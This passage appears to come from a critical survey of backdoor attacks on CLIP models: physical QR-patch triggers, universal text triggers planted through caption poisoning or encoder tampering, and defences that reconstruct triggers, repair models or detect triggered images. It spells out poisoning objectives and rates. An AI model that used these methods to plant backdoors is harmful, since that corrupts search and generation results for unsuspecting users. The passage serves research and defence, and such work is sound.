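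BadCLIP++ had an ASR of 65.03% on these photos. An ordinary BadNets patch had 17.86%, TrojanVQA 16.00%, and the 2024 attack 0%, although all three had worked on at least 97% of images when added digitally. (The appendix says that the 2024 patch did work from some viewpoints, which doesn't fit a rate of zero.)

The paper credits the black-and-white QR pattern, which is plausible because a printer and a phone camera will shift the colours of an optimised patch. But BadCLIP++ also trains with the patch in random positions, while the 2024 attack always put it in the centre. Carlini and Terzis had found that random placement makes a trigger work wherever it appears. Training a coloured patch in random positions would show how much the QR pattern itself contributes.

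Liang and colleagues don't say how many photos they took, so the precision of 65.03% is hard to judge. They describe the trigger as stable under rotation and partial covering, but also list sensitivity to angle, lighting and covering among its limitations. The second description fits the result better, since about one in three photos with the sticker in view failed to produce the target. The trigger is universal in digital tests but much less reliable in photos of a physical sticker.

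## Words as triggers for text queries

When a system searches photos by typed query, an attacker can put the trigger in the query. The trigger might be a made-up word such as "zx", a non-Latin letter that looks like a Latin one, or an ordinary word that people already use in searches.

### Many queries, the same pictures

An image trigger sends any photo to one text. A universal text trigger works the other way round. The same word, added to almost any query, should bring up pictures of the target. Write $t\oplus b$ for the query $t$ with the trigger $b$ added, $X$ for the collection of pictures, and $X^{*}$ for those that show the target:

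$$\exists\,b\;\;\forall t:\;\max_{x\in X^{*}}s(x,t\oplus b)>\max_{x\in X\setminus X^{*}}s(x,t\oplus b)$$

As before, the trigger in practice works on almost all queries, not all of them. The attacker's task is easier because any target picture can rank first, but that picture has to outrank every other picture in the collection. The collection must also contain a target picture, just as an image trigger works only if the target's name is on the user's list.

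The idea of a universal text trigger comes from work on untampered language models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a short string of words that minimises the average loss for a chosen answer over many inputs. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made a model answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. Text triggers, like image triggers, therefore need to be tested on a clean model as a control.

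Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, planted such a trigger in CLIP's text encoder and changed nothing else. They trained a copy $\tilde{g}$ of the clean encoder $g$ to lower

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\left(\tilde{g}(t_i\oplus b),\,g(t^{*})\right)$$

while keeping its embeddings of ordinary text close to the original ones. Every caption $t_i$ with the trigger should get the embedding that the clean encoder gives to the target text $t^{*}$. Because the loss averages over many unrelated captions, it asks directly for a universal trigger. In one version the trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter. Their main test was image generation, where parts of the original prompt sometimes survived in the picture. They also put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a search engine for the LAION-5B collection, and it returned images close to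 the targets. That was a demonstration with one prompt and 32 different trigger characters, so it doesn't show how often a trigger works across queries.

A single word can override a whole sentence because of how the encoder combines words. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 375 ordinary texts with 375 triggered ones. Most of the encoder's attention went to the opening marker in ordinary texts, but shifted to the trigger in triggered ones. The internal representations of all the words in the triggered texts also became alike, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. Some image triggers take over the encoder's attention in a similar way.

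### Captions that leave the trigger as the only clue

Struppek and colleagues' attacker controls the training, but the attacker in *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) can only add captioned images to data that someone else will train on. Each poisoned pair combines a photo of the target, a boat, with an unrelated caption followed by the trigger. For example, the caption might describe zebras on a plain and end in "zx".

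The captions vary and only the trigger recurs, just as the checkerboard patch recurs across varied photos. If many captions also mentioned water or a harbour, the model could learn to match those words with boats and would rely less on the trigger.

Yao and colleagues therefore choose captions that are thoroughly about another class. For each candidate, they remove a few words at a time to find the part that describes the background. Let $S$ be what remains of the caption, $x$ its original photo, and $Z$ the average text embedding of several prompts that name the class. The background is the remainder with the highest score on

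$$\cos(g(S),f(x))-\cos(g(S),Z)$$

so it should fit the photo without naming the class. They then rank the captions by how close this background lies to $Z$. A caption about zebras on grassland ranks above one about people watching zebras from a tent, because even without the word "zebra" the first still suggests one.

A decoder network then generates new versions of the best captions, guided by the photos they came from. Its output tends to be repetitive, so a filter keeps the versions that share the fewest words. With the trigger "zx", this filter and a more varied search for wordings together raised the hit rate at 1 from 77.57% to 92.66%, and the share of distinct word pairs from 0.56 to 0.97. This is good evidence for the explanation above, since the trigger is a clearer cue when the captions have less else in common.

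### Retrieval results and defences

Yao and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and, separately, on a million from YFCC15M, a noisier collection. For the word trigger, they used 20 boat photos with five captions each, 100 pairs in total, or 0.01% of the data. For the sentence trigger, "Please return high-quality results", they used 50 boat photos. They tested on COCO, a separate set of captioned photos, by adding the trigger to captions from all its classes.

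A clean model put a boat first for 0.38% of queries. The paper reports the same clean hit rates for both datasets, although the two models differ greatly in accuracy, so one set may be a copying error. The table gives the hit rate at 1 for the models trained on Conceptual Captions. RoCLIP is a training method that matches each image with a similar caption from a pool instead of the image's own caption. The other two defences are described earlier.

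| Trigger and captions | No defence | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "zx", random captions | 72.13% | 37.85% | 66.65% | 13.63% |
| "zx", chosen captions | 92.66% | 48.21% | 90.66% | 29.72% |
| Sentence, random captions | 64.41% | 57.82% | 56.29% | 20.17% |
| Sentence, chosen captions | 98.68% | 91.15% | 86.63% | 60.96% |

Even random captions produced most of the effect. On YFCC15M, the chosen captions reached 70.62% with the trigger word and 79.10% with the trigger sentence. The triggers are clearly universal over queries in the Conceptual Captions models, though Yao and colleagues tested only one target, boats.

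SafeCLIP cut the word trigger's hit rate by two thirds, but a boat still appeared in the top ten for 67.73% of the queries, which would be enough for the attack to work on many search pages. The abstract's description of the attack as "bypassing" all three defences is fair for CleanCLIP on Conceptual Captions, but less so for SafeCLIP.

They also tried ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a sentence read less naturally. It caught only about 3.2% of the poisoned captions with the sentence trigger, which isn't surprising because the sentence is ordinary English. ONION was designed to catch rare strings such as "zx", but the paper gives no result for that trigger.

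### A re-test in which the attack barely worked

Xiang and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in June 2026, in a wider audit of CLIP backdoors. They used ToxicTextCLIP to poison a model, then swapped its encoders one at a time with those of a clean model. If the backdoor is in the text encoder, a mixed model that contains that encoder should still show the backdoor's effect.

The success rate was 0.13% with both encoders clean, 0.11% with either one poisoned, and 0.09% with both poisoned. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the attack has no stable carrier and, more generally, that poisoning captions doesn't give an attacker control through the text encoder.

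But the two experiments differ long before the encoders change places:

| | Yao and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | untrained model | OpenAI's trained model |
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.01% for "zx" | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Passes through the data | 10 | 5 or 10 |
| Hit rate at 5 on the attack's own test | 98.87% for "zx" | 7.5%, at best 21.5% |

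The last row matters most. In the original experiments, even "zx" on random captions had a hit rate at 5 of 96.74%. The re-test's attack was already far weaker than that before anyone tested which encoder carried it. In the exchange test, the fully poisoned model did no better than the clean one, so there was no effect to trace to either encoder.

Xiang and colleagues tried to strengthen the attack by doubling both the poisoning rate and the number of passes. This gave the 21.5%, but the trigger still lowered the target in the tests of other uses. One of those tests measured whether the trigger moved a target to the top of a short list. It could hardly have shown a gain in the standard version of the attack, because the target was already at the top for 98.5% of the queries without the trigger.

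The conclusion about the text encoder is also hard to reconcile with how retrieval works. Adding a word to the query leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so any change in the ranking must come from the query's embedding, which only the text encoder produces. Poisoning may also have shifted the boat photos' embeddings during training, but the image encoder can't react to a word it never receives. When ToxicTextCLIP succeeds, the text encoder must therefore be responding to the trigger.

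The re-test shows that the attack is less dependable than the first paper suggests, at least on an already trained model. Starting from a trained model can't be the whole explanation, since Bansal and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both planted image patches in OpenAI's models by fine-tuning. Running the random-caption version in Xiang and colleagues' set-up would help explain this result. If that failed too, the problem would probably lie in the training rather than in how they chose the captions.

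Swapping encoders between clean and poisoned versions of Yao and colleagues' models would be the more direct test, but both versions would have to be trained from a common starting point. Two CLIP models trained separately from scratch don't share an embedding space, so a mixed pair would fail even without a backdoor.

### BadTextTower and the query hijack rate

In the same paper, Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower, an attack that deliberately puts the backdoor in the text encoder. They present it as filling a gap, although Struppek and colleagues had altered only CLIP's text encoder in 2022 and had tested the altered encoder in image search. Xiang and colleagues mostly add measurements of the attack's effects on search and selection.

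The attacker trains the text encoder while keeping the image encoder frozen, then releases the model. In the main version, a query about cars that starts with "xbtd" should behave like a query about airplanes. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first makes airplane photos match the triggered car text and moves that text's embedding from "car" towards "airplane". The second keeps ordinary text working as before, and the third stops the trigger from affecting anything else.

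Xiang and colleagues measure the result with the query hijack rate (QHR). They take the ten class descriptions of CIFAR-10, replace the one for cars with its triggered version $t_{\text{car}}\oplus b$, and count how many airplane photos choose it:

$$\mathrm{QHR}=\frac{1}{|X^{*}|}\sum_{x\in X^{*}}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{t}(x)=t_{\text{car}}\oplus b\right]$$

$X^{*}$ contains the airplane photos, and $\hat{t}(x)$ is the description closest to photo $x$. The ordinary airplane description stays on the list, so the triggered car text has to be closer to the photo than that description is. The QHR was 0.991 and fell to 0.001 with the clean text encoder, so practically all of the effect comes from the tampering.

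The name is misleading because the rate is a share of photos, not of queries. A QHR of 0.991 means that one altered query matched 99.1% of the airplane photos. It doesn't show whether the trigger works in other queries.

A high QHR also doesn't show which encoder contains the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the image encoder, they got the same QHR of 0.991, presumably because training can move the airplane photos towards the triggered text instead. The two versions differed in a ranking test, where the trigger raised the hit rate at 1 by 96.5 points when the text encoder was altered and by 21.5 when the image encoder was. Exchanging the encoders is the better evidence that BadTextTower works through text.

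The paper reports an exposure of 0.0017 for uses that rely only on image embeddings. The figure had to be near zero because the image encoder is frozen and can't take a word as input. Elsewhere, the paper more accurately marks this combination of trigger and use as not applicable.

The tests on other tasks are more informative. Xiang and colleagues took 200 COCO queries about cars and searched 5,000 pictures, 250 of them matched to airplanes. Adding "xbtd" to the queries raised the hit rate at 5 from 0% to 100% and the hit rate at 1 by 52.5 points. In another test, a clean image generator made six pictures for each of 500 groups, and CLIP had to pick one from each group. The clean CLIP model picked the target in 24.8% of the groups, while the tampered one, given the trigger, picked it in all 500. A backdoor in the model that chooses among a generator's outputs can therefore control the result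 even when the generator is clean.

### Universal for cars only

Whether BadTextTower's trigger is universal depends on which queries count. Among the car queries from COCO it comes close, at least if a place in the top five is enough. Across all queries it is meant to fail. Part of the third loss term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\neq t_{\text{car}}}\left[1-\cos\left(\tilde{g}(t\oplus b),\,\tilde{g}(t)\right)\right]$$

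which penalises the encoder if "xbtd" changes the embedding of a text about cats, ships or anything else on the list.

Xiang and colleagues repeated the attack with birds and cats in place of cars, and with a second trigger word, and the QHR stayed between 0.991 and 0.994. Each of those results comes from a separately trained model with its own source class, so they show that the method works for several classes, not that one trigger does. BadTextTower is therefore a source-specific backdoor, like the sticker that affects only stop signs. The reported searches all use car queries, so they don't test how completely the trigger fails on other subjects. ToxicTextCLIP and Struppek and colleagues' attack fit the definition of a universal text trigger much better, because both train the model to produce the same result for unrelated texts.

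### Words that people already use

An attacker who uses a made-up word as a trigger has to get it into the user's query. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by offering a tool that supposedly improves people's prompts. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using common words as triggers. Each query in its searches consists of a photo and a text describing what should change in it. The attack is meant to make any query containing "flower" return a picture of Hello Kitty.

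Relabelling every training example that contained "flower" put the picture in the top five for 99.54% of queries containing the word. The figure was 73.52% when only some of those examples were relabelled, and 56.62% when the originals were left alone and poisoned copies were added. Part of the first drop may reflect fewer poisoned examples, but the trend fits the idea that the model learns the most reliable cue. A word that keeps its normal meaning in thousands of other captions is a less reliable cue than "zx".

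A fourth version, which used poisoned texts that ChatGPT wrote without regard to the photos, reached only 2.28%. Random wording evidently isn't enough, perhaps because the trigger has to appear in sentences like the ones people will later type.

If the trigger is a common word, the attacker can't control when the backdoor activates. People who search for flowers get images of Hello Kitty, and someone will probably notice. The reported accuracy on clean inputs doesn't reflect this damage, because Zhang and colleagues count every query containing the trigger word as an attack.

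Backdoors with rare triggers can also damage ordinary queries. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, examined Struppek and colleagues' attack with a black-and-white style as the target. They measured how far each trigger-free prompt's embedding had moved from its place in the clean encoder. Embeddings of prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures had moved 9.43 times as far, on average, as those of matched prompts that didn't. For a backdoor with "dog" as the target, the ratio was 1.50.

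In one example, the tampered encoder led the generator to produce a colour picture when the prompt asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat. The model had become worse at producing the trigger's own target. Chen and Zhu argue that training pulls all the triggered texts into one small region and distorts the existing meanings there. An average over thousands of general captions hides this, since few of them concern the target. Ordinary queries about airplanes, worded in many different ways, could show whether BadTextTower has the same problem. The accuracy test doesn't cover such queries because it uses only ten fixed class descriptions.

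## Recovering a hidden trigger and spotting triggered images

Someone checking a downloaded model for a backdoor has to look for a trigger they have never seen and that may not exist. A universal trigger makes this search feasible because it works on whatever photos the defender has. The defender keeps the suspect model fixed, picks a class, and looks for a single change that makes the model assign all the photos to that class. This is usually called trigger inversion.

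The search can expose a backdoor by finding any change that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger, and often several different patterns do. This makes the search easier, but it also creates its main weakness, because a universal perturbation can have the same effect on a model without a backdoor.

### Why Neural Cleanse misses faint noise

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, looks for a small patch. For each class $c$ it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that make the model answer $c$ on all the sample photos:

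$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_c\big(B(x_i,(m,p))\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The loss $\ell_c$ is low when the model predicts class $c$, and the second term keeps the mask small. In a clean model, every class should need a fairly large patch. In a model with a patch backdoor, the target class needs only about as many pixels as the real trigger, so the method flags its abnormally small mask.

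Bai and colleagues' noise changes each colour value by at most 4/255, but it covers the whole image. A mask could imitate it by laying a nearly transparent picture over the photo. Shifting a pixel of medium brightness by 4/255 requires a mask value of about 0.03. Summed over all 50,176 pixels, this gives a penalty of roughly 1,570, six times that of an opaque 16 × 16 patch, even though nobody could see the noise. The penalty measures area when it should measure visibility, and according to Jindal and colleagues, it drives the search towards a few pixels with extreme values.

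On Caltech101, Neural Cleanse found a pattern that made every prompt-tuned CLIP model, including the clean one, assign more than 99% of images to the target class. The pattern's mask covered the equivalent of 9,875 pixels in the clean model and 3,836 in the one with Bai and colleagues' backdoor. This reduction in size was rarely enough to reveal the target. Across 50 models, Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 4 of the 40 that had one, and it wrongly flagged 140 classes.

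### CLIP-Inspector

CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues published in April 2026, searches for faint noise over the whole image. It is meant for an auditor who has the delivered model, a list of possible targets, and 1,000 unlabelled photos that need not resemble the customer's. For each class $c$ it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s_c(x_i+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}s_k(x_i+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\frac{4}{255}$$

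Here $s_k(x)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and the prompt for class $k$, including the context that the prompt network produces for that image. The bracketed term is the margin, the score of $c$ minus the highest score among the other classes. If $c$ scores 0.25 and the other classes score 0.28 and 0.20, the margin is −0.03, and the search targets only the gap to 0.28, since that gap determines whether the model predicts $c$.

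Jindal and colleagues compared this margin objective with two others on four datasets, using Bai and colleagues' backdoor. Triggers reconstructed with the margin had an average ASR of 91.09%, compared with 81.45% for the usual classification loss and 77.66% for raising the target's similarity without regard to the rivals. For UnivIntruder, which attacked untampered classifiers, ignoring the rivals weakened the attack far more. A planted backdoor presumably already favours the target over all its rivals, so even a crude search tends to find it.

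The auditor now has two numbers for each class: the ASR $a_c$ of its reconstructed noise on separate photos, and the average loss $l_c$ during the search. A backdoor should give a high ASR and a low loss, so the score combines them:

$$S_c=\frac{a_c-\bar{a}}{\sigma_a}-\frac{l_c-\bar{l}}{\sigma_l}$$

The bars are averages over the classes and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations. CLIP-Inspector then rescales the $S_c$ values to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and flags the model if the largest rescaled value is at least 2. The other classes serve as the baseline, so the auditor doesn't need a clean model for comparison. In the Caltech101 model with Bai and colleagues' backdoor, the noise for the target class worked on 94.74% of images and the noise for the next-easiest class worked on 28.47%.

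The method flagged only one of ten clean models with a threshold of 2, though if the scores of 50 harmless classes followed a bell curve, the largest would exceed 2 in about 68% of clean models. This may be because Jindal and colleagues, as they mention in their appendix, treat a class's score as invalid if its noise works on fewer than half of the photos. In the clean Caltech101 model, the noise for even the easiest class worked on only about a third.

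### How reliable the verdict is

The 50 test models cover ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. The backdoors use the four triggers compared earlier: Bai and colleagues' noise, a blended pattern, WaNet's warp and SIBA's sparse noise. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 models correctly (94%), compared with the 40 it would have got right by labelling every model backdoored. It wrongly flagged the clean aircraft model and missed two backdoors, WaNet on textures and Bai and colleagues' noise on satellite photos. The tables also imply that it flagged the satellite model with WaNet for the wrong class, which still counts as correct because the model is backdoored.

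The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CLIP-Inspector's AUROC was 0.973. Neural Cleanse had 0.495, and Pixel Backdoor, a later method that penalises the number of changed pixels, had 0.687.

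Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to around 45%. Even a 10% rate would be a nuisance, because if one delivered model in a hundred had a backdoor, about nine alarms in ten would be false.

Jindal and colleagues attribute the three errors to CLIP's trouble telling apart the classes in those datasets. For the satellite photos, the reason may be simpler. With only ten classes, a single outlier can't be more than about three standard deviations from the mean, however strong the backdoor, while with 50 classes it can reach seven.

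The method also detects triggers that look nothing like the noise it searches for. It identified the target in all ten models with the blended pattern, which is at least ten times as strong as the search allows, and in eight of the ten with WaNet's warp. It also worked on three CLIP models with poisoned image encoders, although the reconstructed noise had an ASR of only 62.4% on the one whose trigger was written text. Jindal and colleagues didn't test the method on Liang and colleagues' optimised patches.

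They recommend at least 1,000 photos, because the average ASR of the reconstructed trigger fell from 95.28% to 89.18% with 500 photos and to about 60% with 100. But the search goes through the photos once, in batches of 32, so fewer photos also mean fewer steps. When they kept all 1,000 photos but halved the number of steps by doubling the batch size, the ASR was 88.5%, almost the same as with 500 photos. A defender with only 100 photos might therefore be able to reconstruct an effective enough trigger by going through them ten times.

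Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on one A100 graphics card. No scan covered more than 50 classes, and the scanned classes always included the true target. Scanning all of ImageNet's classes at that speed could take most of a day, and each additional class adds another chance of a false alarm.

In a further test, the attacker knew how CLIP-Inspector works and trained the backdoor to be harder to reconstruct. This weakened the attack, whose average ASR fell from 99.04% to 64.07% on seen classes and from 96.70% to 48.02% on unseen ones. Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector still found 8 of the 10 backdoors. They exclude the human-actions model because its reconstructed noise worked on only 30.96% of images, but the noise for textures, at 31.54%, fails the same condition, so the count should be 7. They tested only one adaptation, which is weak support for their conclusion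 that any adaptation would "inevitably harm the attacker's objective".

### Training the reconstructed trigger away

The reconstructed noise can also help repair the model. The defender adds it to clean photos, keeps their true labels, and trains the prompt network a little further, so that the noise stops changing the answer. Unlike detection, this repair requires labelled photos from the customer's task. Jindal and colleagues compared the repair with three controls and measured the ASR of the attacker's real trigger in each case. The averages cover the four attacks and the adapted one.

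| Photos used for the repair | ASR, average | ASR, Bai and colleagues' noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| Clean photos | 64.6% | 85.2% |
| Photos with random noise | 52.7% | 73.3% |
| Photos with noise reconstructed for a wrong class | 47.0% | 60.3% |
| Photos with noise reconstructed for the flagged class | 6.1% | 7.6% |

Average clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 80.6% to 80.8%. With the flagged class's noise, the attack success rate fell below 10% for every attack. SIBA's backdoor is weak, and its success rate also fell below 10% under all the controls, so the other attacks are a better test.

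Some recent repairs, including repulsive visual prompt tuning and UBT, both described earlier, don't reconstruct the trigger, so the defender has no trigger to show anyone else. UBT limits its forgetting to selected tokens, the small units that the encoders process, but it needs suspect training pairs, which someone who has only downloaded a model won't have.

### InverTune guesses the target first

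InverTune, which Sun and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, uses the model itself to identify a likely target, so it doesn't have to test every possible one.

Researchers computed an untargeted universal perturbation for a model with Liang and colleagues' 2024 backdoor, whose target was "mushroom". The perturbation had to cause errors, but not any particular error. The model labelled 6 of 50,000 ImageNet photos "mushroom" without the perturbation and 48,623 with it.

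InverTune therefore picks the class whose share of the answers rises most:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\big[P_{\text{adv}}(c)-P_{\text{clean}}(c)\big]$$

where $P_{\text{adv}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the shares with and without the perturbation. This identified the target for all six attacks in the test, though for WaNet only just. "Mushroom" rose by 26.38 points there and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 25.99.

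Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of the backdoor, in which the trigger moves every photo's embedding by the same vector $v$:

$$f(B(x,\delta))\approx f(x)+v$$

If $v$ points towards the target's text, moving along it is the easiest way to cause an error, so an untargeted search should also find that direction. The paper presents this as a theorem, which states that the perturbation is "functionally equivalent" to the trigger. But the proof assumes that faint noise can push embeddings along $v$ more easily than in other directions, which is most of what it needs to show.

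Their own measurements are also evidence against equivalence. Perturbed and triggered photos formed separate clusters, and when they used the perturbation instead of a reconstructed trigger for the repair, Liang and colleagues' attack still had an ASR of 54.33%. The perturbation and the trigger lead to the same text in different ways, so the perturbation is enough for guessing the target but not for removing the backdoor.

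The second stage reconstructs a trigger for the guessed target, again as a mask and a pattern. Writing $\tilde{x}$ for the photo with the reconstructed trigger, the loss is

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_2\left\|\frac{f(\tilde{x})}{\|f(\tilde{x})\|}-\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}\right\|+\lambda_3\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\tilde{x},x)\big)+\lambda_4\|m\|_1$$

The first term is low when $\tilde{x}$ matches the target's text better than it matches the other texts. The second keeps its embedding close to the original image's embedding. The third keeps the trigger inconspicuous using SSIM, the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and is 1 when they are identical. The last keeps the trigger small.

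Removing the second term lowered the reconstructed trigger's attack success rate from 89.72% to 46.86% for Liang and colleagues' attack, even though this term seems to work against the first. Sun and colleagues say the second term keeps the embeddings stable, but it isn't obvious why constraining the trigger should make it so much stronger.

In its last step, InverTune finds the layers whose average activity changes most when the reconstructed trigger is present. In the ResNet-50 encoder, the change relative to normal activity was 1.38 in the final stage and at most 0.18 in the earlier ones. Within such a layer, InverTune sorts the neurons into two groups by how strongly they react to the trigger and retrains only the more reactive group. One loss trains these neurons to respond to triggered photos as they do to clean ones, and another preserves the model's original image-text similarities.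 When Sun and colleagues removed the second loss, the backdoor vanished, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%.

| Attack | Rise in "mushroom" answers | ASR, real trigger | ASR, reconstructed trigger | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 39.93 points | 87.73% | 83.73% | 0.02% |
| Blended pattern | 61.06 points | 96.35% | 90.21% | 0.14% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 37.40 points | 82.57% | 76.38% | 0.28% |
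| WaNet | 26.38 points | 96.18% | 90.81% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 points | 80.13% | 75.58% | 1.02% |
| Liang and colleagues' patch | 97.23 points | 98.36% | 89.72% | 0.49% |

The average drop over all six attacks was 89.88 points. The abstract gives the "average" reduction as 97.87%, which is the drop for Liang and colleagues' attack on ImageNet. Repairing the model that contained Liang and colleagues' backdoor lowered its clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%.

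InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet photos, a tenth of the number given to competing repair methods, and its final retraining step used only 64. The whole procedure took about two hours on one consumer graphics card.

The repair can fail if the initial guess at the target class is too far off. When Sun and colleagues ran it for "agaric" instead of "mushroom", the ASR still fell to 0.97%. It fell only to 49.38% with "maillot", the third-ranked class, and to 78.88% with "bee", chosen at random. They argue that ImageNet's thousand class names will nearly always include something close to the real target. That seems optimistic for a model that can match images with any text, such as a brand or a person's name.

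InverTune also failed to identify the target when the attacker had poisoned only 0.01% of the fine-tuning data, but that attack had an ASR of only 1.30%. In a model with four backdoors, one round of repair left three with ASRs above 20%, and a second round brought all four below 2.5%.

Two attackers who knew the whole procedure did little better. One reduced the reconstructed trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to 63.51%, compared with 99.34% for the real trigger. InverTune still correctly identified the target, and the repair based on this imperfect reconstruction cut the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%.

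### Did the search find a planted trigger or a natural one?

Any of these searches could find a weakness that CLIP already had before any tampering. For instance, the concentration of answers in InverTune's first stage does not prove tampering, because Huang and colleagues' untargeted perturbation had a similar effect on a clean CLIP model with CIFAR-100 photos. The answers were far more scattered on ImageNet, so a jump of 97 points there is hard to explain without a backdoor. BadEncoder's 4.20 points would be unremarkable in a clean model.

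On a clean model, Sun and colleagues found that the favoured class changed between runs, from "wool" to "desktop computer". A planted target should come up every time, so repeating the search would be an easy check. The reconstruction also failed on the clean model, with ASRs of 0.06% and 0.17% for those two classes. Huang and colleagues showed that there are natural patches that fool CLIP, so the search probably excluded them by requiring a small, inconspicuous trigger. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model and two of a thousand classes.

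The position of a reconstructed patch is another clue to whether it comes from a backdoor or a natural weakness. For BadNets, the patch appeared in the lower right corner, where the attacker had put the real one. There is no particular reason to expect a natural weakness to produce a patch there.

The repairs provide the best evidence. In Jindal and colleagues' controls, training on noise reconstructed for a wrong class left an ASR of 47.0%, compared with 6.1% for the flagged class, so the benefit can't come just from making the model less sensitive to noise. Sun and colleagues trained on noise computed separately for each photo and aimed at "mushroom", which left an ASR of 33.42%, compared with 0.49% for the reconstructed trigger. Their comparison would be cleaner if all the photos had shared the same noise, because the two training sets differ both in where the noise came from and in whether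 it was universal.

Neither paper reports testing the reconstructed trigger on a matching clean model, which is a necessary control for any optimised trigger. Jindal and colleagues had trained a clean model for each of their ten datasets, so the test would have taken very little extra work.

This matters more for auditing a model than for repairing one. A repair only has to stop the attacker's trigger from working, but an auditor who accuses a provider of tampering needs to rule out the natural explanation.

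### Spotting triggered images with contrasting prompts

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and check each image as it arrives. BDetCLIP, by Niu and colleagues, does this using text. GPT-4 writes several sentences describing the features of each class, such as a goldfish's colours and fins. It also writes a short sentence unrelated to the class, which the defender appends to the ordinary prompt, as in "A photo of a goldfish. The train was late again."

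A clean photo generally matches the descriptions better than the prompts with irrelevant sentences. The idea is that a triggered photo's embedding reflects the trigger more than the picture, so it should react less to the change of text. Let $d_c$ be the average embedding of the descriptions of class $c$ and $r_c$ that of the prompt with the irrelevant sentence, both scaled to length one. BDetCLIP adds up the differences over all classes,

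$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{c}\left[\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}\cdot d_c-\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}\cdot r_c\right]$$

and flags the image if $\Omega(x)$ is below a threshold. It needs only the embeddings, not the model's parameters. Checking 50,000 images took about three minutes, or 4 milliseconds each, not counting the time to write the texts.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The image's embedding is a common factor, so

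$$\Omega(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}\cdot D\qquad\text{with}\qquad D=\sum_c(d_c-r_c)$$

For a given list of classes, $D$ is a fixed vector, so BDetCLIP measures how far each image's embedding points in that direction. If a trigger gathers the embeddings of all photos containing it into a narrow cone, those photos get nearly the same score. The method works if the cone is separated from ordinary photos along $D$. If the cone lies among real photos of the target, triggered images should score about as well as real photos of bananas.

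The results fit this interpretation. The next table compares BDetCLIP's AUROC for telling triggered images from clean ones with that of the best of three older methods, which alter the image and check how the model's output changes. The target is "banana" in every row but the last, where it is "face".

| Attack | BDetCLIP | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.930 | 0.827 |
| Blended pattern | 0.932 | 0.954 |
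| SSBA | 0.927 | 0.515 |
| Liang and colleagues' 2024 patch | 0.694 | 0.794 |
| The same model after CleanCLIP | 0.909 | 0.732 |
| Bai and colleagues' noise | 0.977 | 0.987 |

BDetCLIP does worst on the patch that Liang and colleagues optimised to resemble real bananas. Repairing the model with CleanCLIP makes detection much easier, even though the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time afterwards. Perhaps the repair moves the triggered photos away from the banana photos without breaking their link to the caption.

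For Bai and colleagues' attack, Niu and colleagues had to adapt the irrelevant prompts to the learned context. They present their score of 0.977 as strong by comparing it with the 0.428 of TeCo, one of the older methods, but STRIP, the simplest of the three, scored 0.987.

An AUROC doesn't show how many triggered images will get through, because that depends on the detection threshold. Niu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the lowest score in a small set of clean images, so that none of them is flagged. Using more clean images will probably lower that minimum and let more triggered images through.

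The wording of the texts also affects detection. When the irrelevant sentences could have up to 30 words instead of 10, the AUROC for a blended pattern with the target "ant" fell from 0.887 to 0.644.

### Finding the region that contains the trigger

CLIPGuard, the region-level defence that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published in September 2026, looks for the trigger in the image itself. It starts with the cells of a grid, and scores each by how far the embedding moves without it:

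$$\Delta_i=\|f(x^{(i)})-f(x)\|$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the photo with cell $i$ covered. In the most sensitive areas, a segmentation model outlines the separate shapes. CLIPGuard then paints over each shape with plausible background and checks two things, how far the embedding moves and how much the similarity to CLIP's top answers drops. If the two together exceed a threshold, the painted version replaces the original.

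It also stores the embeddings of shapes it has removed, so that it can recognise the same trigger in later images. This shortcut relies on the trigger being universal, because an input-specific trigger might never appear twice.

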